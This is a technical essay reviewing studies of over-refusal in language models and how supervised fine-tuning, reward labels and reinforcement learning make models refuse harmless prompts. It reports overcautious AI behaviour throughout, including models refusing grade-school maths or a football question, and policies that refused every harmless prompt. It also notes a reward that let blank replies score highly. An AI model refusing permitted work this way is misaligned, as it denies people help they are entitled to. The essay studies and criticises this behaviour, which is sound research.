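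Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The formulas for the ideal policy treat each prompt separately, so under those formulas, adding other prompts would change nothing. If the new mix did help, then the exaggerated responses were probably spreading from one kind of prompt to another, or training had stopped far short of the optimum. But the researchers report no measurements of the improvement, so other changes to the project could have contributed.

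### A different diagnosis in December

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions and that, after one objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. This time they attributed the behaviour to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

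Too much optimization and badly chosen labels can both contribute to blanket refusal, but they imply different things about the reward model's accuracy. If crowdworkers preferred evasive answers, a reward model that scored those answers highly was predicting their preference correctly. The policy then amplified that preference, and a gold model built from the same labels would also have scored evasive answers highly.

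For the December paper, crowdworkers compared checkpoints again, this time with instructions to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses over the more evasive one. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of the policy trained on the older human labels fell late in training. But scores from a separate model, which predicted how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, showed the same policy becoming steadily less harmful, so a developer with only those scores would have kept training.

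Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the rating fell because the policy was becoming more evasive, but they did not count evasive responses. A falling rating alone doesn't identify the cause. The rating of a policy trained only to be helpful fell too, probably because it had become more willing to assist with dangerous tasks. These comparisons also used prompts meant to provoke harm, so they show that labels rewarded a bad way of declining harmful requests, but they don't show that the policy over-refused harmless ones.

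#### What overtraining produced under other labels

For their new method, the researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that followed written principles. The resulting policies were "virtually never evasive". Policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards harmful requests or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea at length, then assured the user that they were worthy and offered to listen.

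Overtraining again produced a stock response, but this time it wasn't a refusal. This fits the view that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever the reward favours and has no particular tendency towards refusal. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the new policies also started from a model that had learned to imitate thoughtful, engaged responses.

The same project came close to testing the effect of label strength. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were almost always near 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% improved the policy slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved it more. Without a limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 between two responses, and a 99% preference to 4.6, so the tighter limit greatly reduced the lead any response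 could gain. The researchers judged the results by reading them and did not measure refusals.

#### Evasion without reinforcement learning

Selecting responses with a reward model may have been enough on its own to make a model evasive. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic study, compared four kinds of model while people tried to provoke harmful responses from them. One kind used a reward model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness to choose among 16 samples (best-of-16). It was the hardest to provoke, and the researchers had the impression that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

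Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. If the impression is right, evasive responses must already have been fairly common among the samples, and the reward model must have ranked them well above the alternatives. A lead of 0.20 would probably not be enough, judging by the earlier best-of-16 calculation. So *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* points to a strong preference for evasion on harmful prompts and provides no evidence about a mild preference on harmless ones.

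### Separating the labels from the optimizer

None of these projects varied how strongly the labels favored refusal independently of the strength of optimization. Bai and colleagues say they could train a policy that avoided sensitive subjects or one that nearly always engaged with them by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. But changing that balance changes both the reward and the prompts, so we can't tell how much of the avoidance came from the labels and how much from the optimizer.

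A direct test would use four versions of one set of comparisons, differing only in whether refusals win 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% of the mixed pairs on harmless prompts. The researcher would train a reward model on each version and optimize the same starting policy against each reward model at several KL coefficients. If the starting policy refuses 5% of harmless prompts, the odds formula gives the following refusal rates.

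| Refusals win | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of mixed pairs | 4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 6% | 28% | 74% |
| 60% | 7% | 75% | 99% |

Real runs would not match these numbers, for the same reasons the formula is imprecise. But if amplification explains over-refusal, stronger optimization should raise the refusal rate when refusals win most mixed pairs and lower it when they lose most of them. If the rate rises in every row, that would suggest a cause other than the labels on those prompts, such as refusals spreading from harmful prompts.

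### What to log in a new run

Most developers won't run that experiment, but they can record enough during an ordinary run to narrow down the cause. The first checkpoint should be the policy before any reinforcement learning, and several more should come early because some of Rafailov's runs peaked quickly.

1. **Refusal rate on harmless prompts.** Keep the prompts, system prompt and counting method the same at every checkpoint, and include matching harmful prompts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 responses per checkpoint.
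2. **KL divergence from the starting policy.** Record it separately for harmless sensitive prompts, harmful prompts and everything else, because a large change on a few prompts barely moves the overall average.
3. **Reward by type of prompt.** Within each type, record the average score of refusals and of answers. Note where each average falls in the range of scores in the comparison data, as Bai and colleagues did.
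4. **Fresh labels on mixed pairs.** Sample the pairs from the current checkpoint and have one group of labelers judge them under the original instructions and another under instructions that match the developer's policy.

The scores in the third item show how much of a rise in reward came from refusing more often. If the refusal rate goes from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the average reward changes by

$$(q_1 - q_0) \times \text{starting gap} \;+\; q_1\,\Delta_R \;+\; (1 - q_1)\,\Delta_A$$

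where $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_A$ are the changes in the average scores of refusals and answers. Suppose that the reward on harmless sensitive prompts rises by 1.5 while refusals go from 5% to 74% with a starting gap of 0.20. The switch to refusing accounts for 0.14 of the rise, and the rest comes from higher-scoring refusals and answers. A developer watching only the total reward would see a large improvement and have no reason to suspect that the policy had stopped answering.

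Taken together, the records point to different causes.

| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Reward gap on those prompts | Labelers under the original instructions | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start, then flat | Any | Any | The starting policy already refused |
| Rises | Positive | Prefer refusals | Optimization amplified the labelers' preference |
| Rises | Positive | Prefer answers | The policy exploited an error in the reward model |
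| Rises | Zero or negative | Prefer answers | Refusals spread from other prompts, or a few refusals scored unusually high |

Only the third row is a clear candidate for overoptimization by the labelers' standard. Confirming it requires the same labelers to compare the later policy's responses with the earlier one's. In the second row, the labelers may well approve of the later policy. In that case, the developer can use the labels collected under its own rules to check whether the instructions to labelers were at fault.

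## Checking models trained only by imitation

Models trained only by supervised learning provide a control for the theory, because reinforcement learning can't have caused their refusals. If they refuse harmless prompts, over-refusal doesn't require reward optimization.

Several groups have trained models only by imitation and found that they over-refuse. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the starting checkpoint had earlier preference training and on who wrote the refusals the models imitated.

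### Adding refusals to ordinary training data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three pretrained models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, without a reward model. They trained each on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with responses, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Most of the safety examples paired a request from Anthropic's red-teaming data with a refusal.

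| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Result for LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions |
| 100 | 0.5% | Responses to harmful prompts start to become less harmful |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.4–4.8% | Responses to harmful prompts are much less harmful |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | Exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 safe prompts |

The safe prompts came from an early version of XSTest, and exaggerated caution grew as the researchers added safety examples. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of the trend than of the exact rate for any given number of safety examples.

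General benchmarks did not reveal the over-refusal. Adding 2,000 safety examples to LLaMA 7B's training data changed its score on a reading test from 77.2% to 77.1% and its win rate on general instructions from 30% to 33%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats the recipe on newer pretrained models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 safety examples. After training, the two larger models rejected more than 90% of toxic prompts and the smallest rejected more than 75%. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that merely looked toxic exceeded 20%.

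### Over-refusal during a training run

More training on the same data can also make a model over-refuse. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested four pretrained models on XSTest at several stages of fine-tuning. Early on, the models rarely refused safe prompts but were not very safe. As training continued, they became safer but also refused more safe prompts.

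Most of these runs contained no example refusals. The researchers combined 20,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 toxic prompts and harmful responses, and trained the models *not* to produce the harmful responses. One version minimized

$$-\log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harmful response. Lowering $p$ means raising the probability of something else, but the formula doesn't specify what. A refusal is a natural alternative, since pretrained models have already seen refusals in ordinary text. The other version also steered the model away from words with similar meanings.

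For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with safe responses in place of the harmful ones, as in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. All the runs fell along the same curve when plotted by safety and over-refusal. This supports the claim that over-refusal can arise without example refusals. It does not support Lu and colleagues' broader conclusion that example refusals are not the reason for over-refusal, because they could still be the cause in models that imitate them.

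### How refusals become attached to harmless words

An SFT example doesn't identify which part of the prompt made a refusal appropriate, so the model can use any cue that predicts one.

Suppose that 200 training prompts contain the word "kill" and receive refusals, while only two contain it and receive answers. A model that refused every prompt containing the word would be right 99% of the time, so training would do little to teach it the difference between killing a person and killing a Linux process. Adding 200 answered prompts with the same word would cut that accuracy to about 50%, and the model would have to learn a better cue.

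*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless cues refusal triggers. In one of its examples, a model trained to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video can learn to associate refusal with creating videos, endorsing products or even the phrase "Can you help me".

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training prompt. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then produced three more versions of each rewrite, each further from the original than the last.

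The training objective was

$$\alpha \times \text{loss on refusals} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{loss on answers}$$

so $\alpha = 1$ means training on refusals alone. The table gives the percentage of harmless rewrites refused by an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which someone had already modified to refuse less.

| Harmless rewrite | Before SFT | Refusals alone ($\alpha = 1$) | Mostly answers ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
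|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details may be dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The rise from 3.6% to 100% is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything. This one refused 96% of even the most distant rewrites. The last column is better evidence, because that model was also trained on answers. Its refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as the prompts became less like the harmful ones.

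The same pattern appeared in the internal representations of a second model, Llama 2 7B chat. Xue and colleagues trained it on refusals alone and compared its representations of everyday requests with those of the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the results from the rewrites.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this spread to similarity between prompts, which it also measures. A small training step on prompt $x$ changes the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to $K(x', x)$, which is high when changing the weights affects the first word of both responses in much the same way. $K$ was high between 25 toxic prompts and 25 harmless ones that look toxic, and it stayed high throughout SFT.

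The refusals also matter because they are so repetitive. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the gradients, or proposed weight changes, from three sets of 200 examples. If the gradients in a set point in similar directions, a few directions account for most of their total squared size. The top ten directions accounted for 78% of that total when harmful prompts were paired with refusals, 57% when harmless prompts were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when those harmless prompts were paired with helpful answers. Repeated refusal text therefore explains part of why these updates reinforce each other, and the harmful prompts add to the effect.

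### Which harmless examples the model sees

If models learn to associate refusal with harmless cues, the effect should depend on whether they also see those cues in prompts that get answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages for the uncensored Llama 3 model.

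| Test prompts | Before training | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, matched | Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | Reinforcement learning, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Benign half of JailbreakBench refused | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 | 18 |
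| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

After SFT with Alpaca, the model refused nearly all of the maths questions. This is blanket refusal, since nothing about a grade-school maths problem looks dangerous. After SFT with the matched examples instead, it refused only 1% of them. The contrast was smaller for an uncensored Qwen2.5 model, which refused 30% of maths questions with Alpaca and none with the matched examples.

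A further test supports the trigger explanation. When the researchers made the harmless training examples less similar to the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% for one version and 60% for another. The harmless examples therefore helped because they resembled the harmful prompts, not just because they put some answers in the data. This also makes matched examples a possible remedy.

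The maths result can't be typical of SFT with Alpaca, because Bianchi's models were trained on a similar number of Alpaca examples and still handled general instructions well. Something else in the training, such as the weight on refusals or the starting checkpoint, must have contributed.

Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but their figures show that after SFT the Llama model refused more often than the starting model on all five harmless tests. Their combined safety score is also unreliable. The starting Llama model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another, even though its results on every test are identical, so the separate refusal rates are more useful.

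#### The runs with verifiable rewards

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO with a KL penalty and a fixed rule that checked whether a response was harmful. No labelers' choices went into the reward, so it contained no mild human preference for refusal that training could amplify. Even so, with Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals rose from 10% to 67% on the benign JailbreakBench prompts and from 17% to 98% on the hard OR-Bench prompts.

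These increases suggest that over-refusal during reinforcement learning doesn't always come from labels that favor refusal. The policy could have learned from the rule to refuse harmful prompts, then also refused harmless prompts that resembled them.

The model, by contrast, refused none of the maths questions after reinforcement learning, compared with 96% after SFT on the same harmless data. But it also answered more harmful prompts after reinforcement learning, 8.2% against 1.4%, so the two runs may not have pushed equally hard towards refusing. The result therefore doesn't yet show that reinforcement learning spreads refusals less. Better comparisons run both methods on the same safety data and match how safe the resulting models are.

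### Refusal margins

Counting refusals can miss a change that hasn't yet altered the response. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the refusal preference margin, which for a harmless prompt $x$ is

$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

for one particular refusal and one particular answer. A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher log-likelihood to the refusal.

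Their analysis shows when learning to refuse harmful prompts raises this margin. Let $g_R$ and $g_A$ be the gradients of the loss for the refusal and for the answer, and $\bar g$ the average gradient from harmful prompts with refusals. A training step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta \bar g$ from the weights. The gradient of the margin is $g_A - g_R$, so a small step changes the margin by about

$$\eta\,(g_R - g_A) \cdot \bar g$$

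The margin rises if the lesson from harmful prompts points more in the direction of refusing the harmless prompt than of answering it.

The researchers derived a stricter condition that guarantees the margin will rise after a small enough step, and checked it on 200 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. It held for 70–84% of them, depending on the model and the training stage. Because the condition is stricter than necessary, the margin should rise for at least that share of prompts. The predictions were only moderately informative, though. Their rank correlation with the changes after an actual step was between 0.24 and 0.37.

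Those steps used harmful prompts alone. The full SFT data contained 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless but risky-looking prompts with answers. Training on the whole set *lowered* the average margin:

| Model | Margin before SFT | Margin after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.187 | −0.086 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.215 | −0.093 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.159 | −0.081 |

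SFT therefore does not consistently push a model toward over-refusal. Training on refusals of harmful prompts raises the margin on similar harmless ones, but training on answers to harmless prompts can lower it by more.

A lower margin doesn't guarantee fewer refusals either. After SFT, Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%, but Gemma's compliance fell from 62% to 58%. The margin covers only two of the many responses a model could give, so testers who use it should also count refusals.

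Chen and colleagues caution that they have not shown these conflicting gradients to be the only cause of over-refusal. Their models had also been through preference training before the experiment, which could have caused some of the conflict they measured.

### Inherited preference training

A study that uses only SFT can still start from a model shaped by reinforcement learning. Developers have usually already trained their chat models on preferences, and further SFT doesn't erase the effects of that training. If such a model over-refuses after SFT, the new examples may have strengthened a tendency it already had.

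"Uncensored" models don't avoid the problem. People often make them by training a finished chat model to stop refusing, or by editing its weights. The resulting model may rarely refuse but still have internal features it learned earlier for recognizing and refusing sensitive prompts. Training it on a few hundred refusals might then bring the old behaviour back, which would be much easier than teaching it from scratch.

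*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* includes two uncensored models. The Qwen model has "Instruct" in its name, the usual label for a finished chat model. The Llama 3 model's name, Lexi-Uncensored, doesn't show whether its makers started with Meta's pretrained model or its chat model. Low refusal rates before the experiment, such as 0% on maths, don't show this either, because a model whose habit of refusing has been suppressed can look like one that never had the habit until something revives it.

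A tester can distinguish them by fine-tuning the uncensored model and the pretrained model from the same family on the same SFT data. If refusals spread much further in the uncensored model, inherited training is a likely reason. The pretrained models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* over-refused, but less extremely than the uncensored Llama model. The studies used different data and prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to the checkpoint alone.

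Even pretrained models may show some influence of earlier chat training, because their training text can include conversations with chat models that people have posted online, including refusals. This is less of a worry for the original LLaMA models, which came out in early 2023, than for Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.

Starting refusal rates need the same care as starting checkpoints. Using keyword matching, Xue and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B chat refused 5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. In Chen's study, GPT-5.1 judged that the same model failed to comply with 74% of nearly the same set. A tester can't compare these rates because the studies used different counting methods.

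### Who wrote the refusals

Imitation also passes on the habits of whoever wrote the examples. A model that fits its training data perfectly refuses each kind of prompt as often as the author did. Suppose the author is a model whose refusal rate on some harmless prompts rose from 5% to 74% during reinforcement learning, as in the earlier calculation with a 55% win rate. A second model that imitated its responses to those prompts would also refuse 74% of them. It would learn the amplified preference from the examples, even though its own training used no reward model.

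| Study | Starting models | Source of the safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Pretrained | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | Pretrained | GPT-4o |
| Lu and colleagues, main runs | Pretrained | None, since training penalized harmful responses |
| Xue and colleagues | Chat and "uncensored" | A dataset called Llama2 Safety Data |
| Chen and colleagues | Chat | GPT-4o |

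GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are both chat models with preference training. Xiangyu Qi's group built Llama2 Safety Data for its work on shallow safety training. If Llama 2 chat wrote its refusals, as the name suggests, they too came from a reward-trained model.

The risk is greatest when the model that writes the training responses refuses prompts it should have answered. One training example in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* asks for a list of the worst insults, and GPT-3.5-turbo declines because it must avoid insulting language. Many developers would want an answer. If 5% of the 2,000 red-teaming prompts were harmless and GPT-3.5-turbo refused them all, the training data would contain 100 examples of over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed the responses by hand for safety and appropriateness, but an unnecessary refusal can still count as safe.

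Removing refusals of harmless prompts from the training data prevents this, but the remaining refusals keep their original wording, and a reward-trained model may have used the same few phrases in all of them. Chen's gradient comparison suggests that repeated refusal text makes the updates reinforce each other, so stock phrases might spread to more prompts than refusals written for each prompt. None of these studies tested this by changing only the model that wrote the refusals.

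Ordinary instruction data can also contain refusals. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. They also report that MPT-7B-chat, whose training data included Anthropic's comparison dataset, often answered malicious instructions with replies common in that dataset, such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question". Alpaca's responses also came from a closed model, but LLaMA 7B seems to have learned little caution from them, judging by the 44 unsafe responses out of 50.

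The runs without example refusals best address this worry. Lu's models started from pretrained checkpoints and had no refusals to copy in their safety data, so an author's exaggerated caution can hardly explain their over-refusal. But these runs also penalized harmful responses, which isn't pure imitation. The researchers adapted the penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, from a preference-training method, keeping the half that makes the worse response less likely. The experiment therefore shows more convincingly that over-refusal can arise without a reward model than that imitation alone can produce it.

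A cleaner control would start from a pretrained model and use human-written refusals only for prompts that should be refused under the developer's policy. A second run using a chat model's refusals of the same prompts would show how much the result depends on whether a person or a model wrote them.

### What the optimizer can still add

Together, the experiments on pretrained models are strong evidence that a model can over-refuse without reward optimization in its own training. They don't show that optimization adds nothing to over-refusal when a developer does use it.

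The odds formula shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose a model refuses 1% of some harmless prompts before safety training, and SFT raises this to 20%. Reinforcement learning follows at $\tau = 0.1$, with a reward model that has learned a 55% preference for refusals.

| Training | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| SFT refusals only | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7% |
| Both | 65% |

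In this example, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone adds 19 percentage points to the over-refusal rate and reinforcement learning alone adds six, but together they add 64. Most of the increase comes from the combination, so there is no single way to divide it between the two. The model trained only with SFT would over-refuse, and adding reinforcement learning would still more than triple its over-refusal rate.

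The result reverses if labelers slightly prefer answers. If refusals won 45% of mixed pairs, the same reinforcement learning would cut the refusal rate from 20% to about 3%. SFT would then be the only source of over-refusal, and reinforcement learning would remove most of it.

A high refusal rate at a model's SFT checkpoint shows that over-refusal began before the final round of reinforcement learning. To attribute it to imitation alone, the tester also needs to know how the model was trained before SFT and where the example refusals in the SFT data came from.

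## Comparing training methods on the same safety data

To measure how much reinforcement learning adds to over-refusal, researchers have to compare it with other training methods, because experiments on imitation alone can't show its effect. They have to train copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, each with a different method, and count how many harmless prompts each copy refuses.

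### Changing the training method

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Both methods used the prompts from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with responses from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. SFT trained the models to imitate those responses, while in reinforcement learning the models wrote their own and a public reward model scored them. The table gives the percentage of requests refused on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

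| Model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26 | 59 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 51 | 58 |

Both models refused harmful requests seven percentage points more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Their developers wanted this, but a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, and Jia and colleagues did not test harmless sensitive prompts. The first model solved 49.5% of a set of competition math problems after reinforcement learning, up from 46.3%, so it can't have been refusing them all. It could still have been refusing harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Linux process.

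SFT also trained the model to refuse where DeepSeek-R1 refused, while reinforcement learning trained it on the reward model's scores. Some of the seven points may come from that difference.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, measured over-refusal using the safe prompts from XSTest. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct a short round of SFT on reasoning about harmful requests, then continued training from that checkpoint with SFT, GRPO or a variant of DPO. Each method used the same 2,000 prompts and similar amounts of compute. They repeated all the runs with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total.

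As the harmful share of the data rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning became safer but refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts. The SFT and DPO models changed little. At their best settings, the reinforcement learning models combined safety and helpfulness better than the others. Reinforcement learning could therefore lead to either more over-refusal or less, depending on the balance of the data.

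The runs also differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the training method alone. The SFT runs imitated DeepSeek-R1, whose response to a given prompt doesn't depend on how many harmful prompts are in the set. The SFT and DPO runs also used a learning rate 300 times higher than the reinforcement learning runs did. When Kim and colleagues tried other ways of doing SFT, the learning rate affected the results more than the choice of examples did.

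#### Reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone

In an early version of the project, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only. An automatic moderation filter rewarded answers based on how harmful they were, so a refusal, an irrelevant remark or a blank response could all earn the maximum reward. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that "it's better to err on the side of caution" and offered to talk about the rules instead.

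No labeler had preferred that refusal, and the training had included no harmless prompts on which a refusal could earn a reward. The policy had learned to refuse harmful prompts, and this behavior generalized to a harmless one. The same seems to have happened in the reinforcement learning runs on refusal triggers.

The details of the refusal came from the earlier SFT. When the SFT data included some examples with empty reasoning, the model learned from them to skip its reasoning, and reinforcement learning made this its usual response. After reinforcement learning, it told the football fan, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

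Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpful answers, largely prevented the problem. Half of the added prompts were ordinary requests, and the other half came from OR-Bench, whose prompts sound harmful but aren't. Including the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals on XSTest without making the model less safe.

### Changing the reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained policies with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, but with different rewards. One reward came from a reward model trained on human safety labels. The other combined a reward model trained only on helpfulness with a set of written rules.

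The rules rely on simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward model's score. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on sets of four synthetic responses per prompt, ranked according to OpenAI's policy for the experiment. The fitting procedure penalized the weights whenever a better response failed to outscore a worse one by at least 1. On a prompt that the policy says to answer, the rules can therefore lower the score of a refusal directly, without any labeler having compared it with an answer.

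#### A run that refused everything

For the human-feedback version, annotators who knew the policy rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on their ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. This is the clearest published case of blanket refusal after reinforcement learning from human labels, but a mild human preference for refusals doesn't seem to have caused it.

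Mu and colleagues traced the problem to missing comparisons. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses but hadn't said how often a harmless prompt should come with a refusal to rate as bad. Only about a third of the harmless prompts had one. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. Although this data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, the model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers.

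The researchers then replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again. The new policy no longer refused everything. They describe no other change between the two runs, so the change in the reward model's data probably caused this.

According to the odds formula, a reward gap near zero should leave the refusal rate almost unchanged. But the formula treats prompts separately, and this policy was also earning high rewards for refusing harmful prompts. Refusals could have spread from those prompts to harmless ones, where the reward did not discourage them. Alternatively, some refusals could have scored unusually well even though the average gap was near zero. Testing the reward model on mixed pairs from harmless prompts would have revealed its weakness before training, but the labelers' win rate on the few such pairs that existed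 would have looked fine.

#### Results with the corrected data

The human-feedback policy still over-refused after the correction. Researchers who knew the policy judged the largest models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety feedback | 15.3% | 0% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

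Most of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, but the human-feedback policy refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts in a separate automatic test. Its refusals must have been concentrated on the remaining prompts, which came from real conversations that a moderation filter had flagged. By a rough calculation, it refused at least 40% of those. Testing on XSTest alone would have made this policy look much less cautious than it was.

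Comparing the large models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the human-feedback and rule-based policies were also trained on different safety examples during SFT. A comparison of medium-sized models comes closer to isolating it. The paper's list of raw results appears to have two column headings swapped for these runs, so the table below follows the paper's text, which reports a 16-point fall in over-refusal when the rules were added to the human-feedback reward. All figures are percentages.

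| Safety examples in SFT | Reward used in PPO | Over-refusal before PPO | Over-refusal after PPO | Unsafe after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helpfulness | 2.7 | 4.4 | 15.1 |
| None | Helpfulness plus rules | 2.7 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| Human | Human feedback | 11.3 | 24.7 | 0.7 |
| Human | Human feedback plus rules | 11.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness | 10.0 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness plus rules | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

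The standard errors are between one and two points, so some of the smaller changes could be noise, but three changes are too large to be noise.

Human feedback raised over-refusal from 11.3% to 24.7%. With the same SFT data and the same kind of reward model, adding the rules lowered the final rate to 8.3%. The two results are good evidence that the reward, and not just imitation, determined how often the finished policy refused.

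Reinforcement learning also removed some refusals that a model had learned by imitation. After SFT on synthetic safety examples, training with only a helpfulness reward cut over-refusal from 10.0% to 4.4%, though the resulting model gave unsafe responses more often than the model trained with the rules.

The third change is harder to explain. When training started from a model with no safety examples in its SFT data, the rules raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 11.2%, even though they were meant to discourage refusals of harmless prompts. Mislabeled prompts may be part of the reason. The researchers used automatic labels to decide which rules applied, and human labelers disagreed with about 10% of the labels that called for a firm refusal, so the policy may have earned rewards for refusing some prompts it should have answered. The policy could also have learned to refuse where refusal was correct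 and then extended this to other prompts.

#### Whether a small preference could explain the rise

Raising the refusal rate from 11.3% to 24.7% multiplies the odds of refusing by 2.6. If the odds formula applied to the average, a reward gap of 0.05 would be enough to produce this rise at $\tau = 0.05$. With that gap, refusals would win 51.2% of mixed pairs, so a preference too small to detect could account for the whole rise.

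Overoptimization probably isn't the right explanation here. Mu and colleagues had just added low-rated refusals to every harmless prompt, which should have pushed the average gap below zero. They don't report the KL coefficient or the win rate of refusals in mixed pairs, so readers can't check the calculation. Errors on borderline prompts, or refusals spreading from harmful prompts to harmless ones, fit the correction better.

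The human-feedback policy was also the safest in the table, and any reward that pushed harder for safety might have raised over-refusal. But a policy trained with the hand-set rule weights multiplied by ten refused only 12.3% of harmless prompts, while giving unsafe responses 1.4% of the time, close to the human-feedback policy's 0.7%. The extra safety therefore explains at most part of the difference in over-refusal between the human-feedback and rule-based policies.

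Over-refusal also depended on how accurately the grading model applied the rules. On harmless prompts, the total reward misranked 33% of the relevant comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest. Policies trained with larger graders over-refused less. Since the rules stayed the same, errors in the reward can evidently cause over-refusal even when the instructions don't favor it.

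#### Checking other models stage by stage

Few developers report refusals of harmless prompts before and after each training stage, but outsiders can measure them on some open models. Ai2, a research institute, releases checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 after the main stages. A tester could run the same harmless prompts through each checkpoint with no system prompt.

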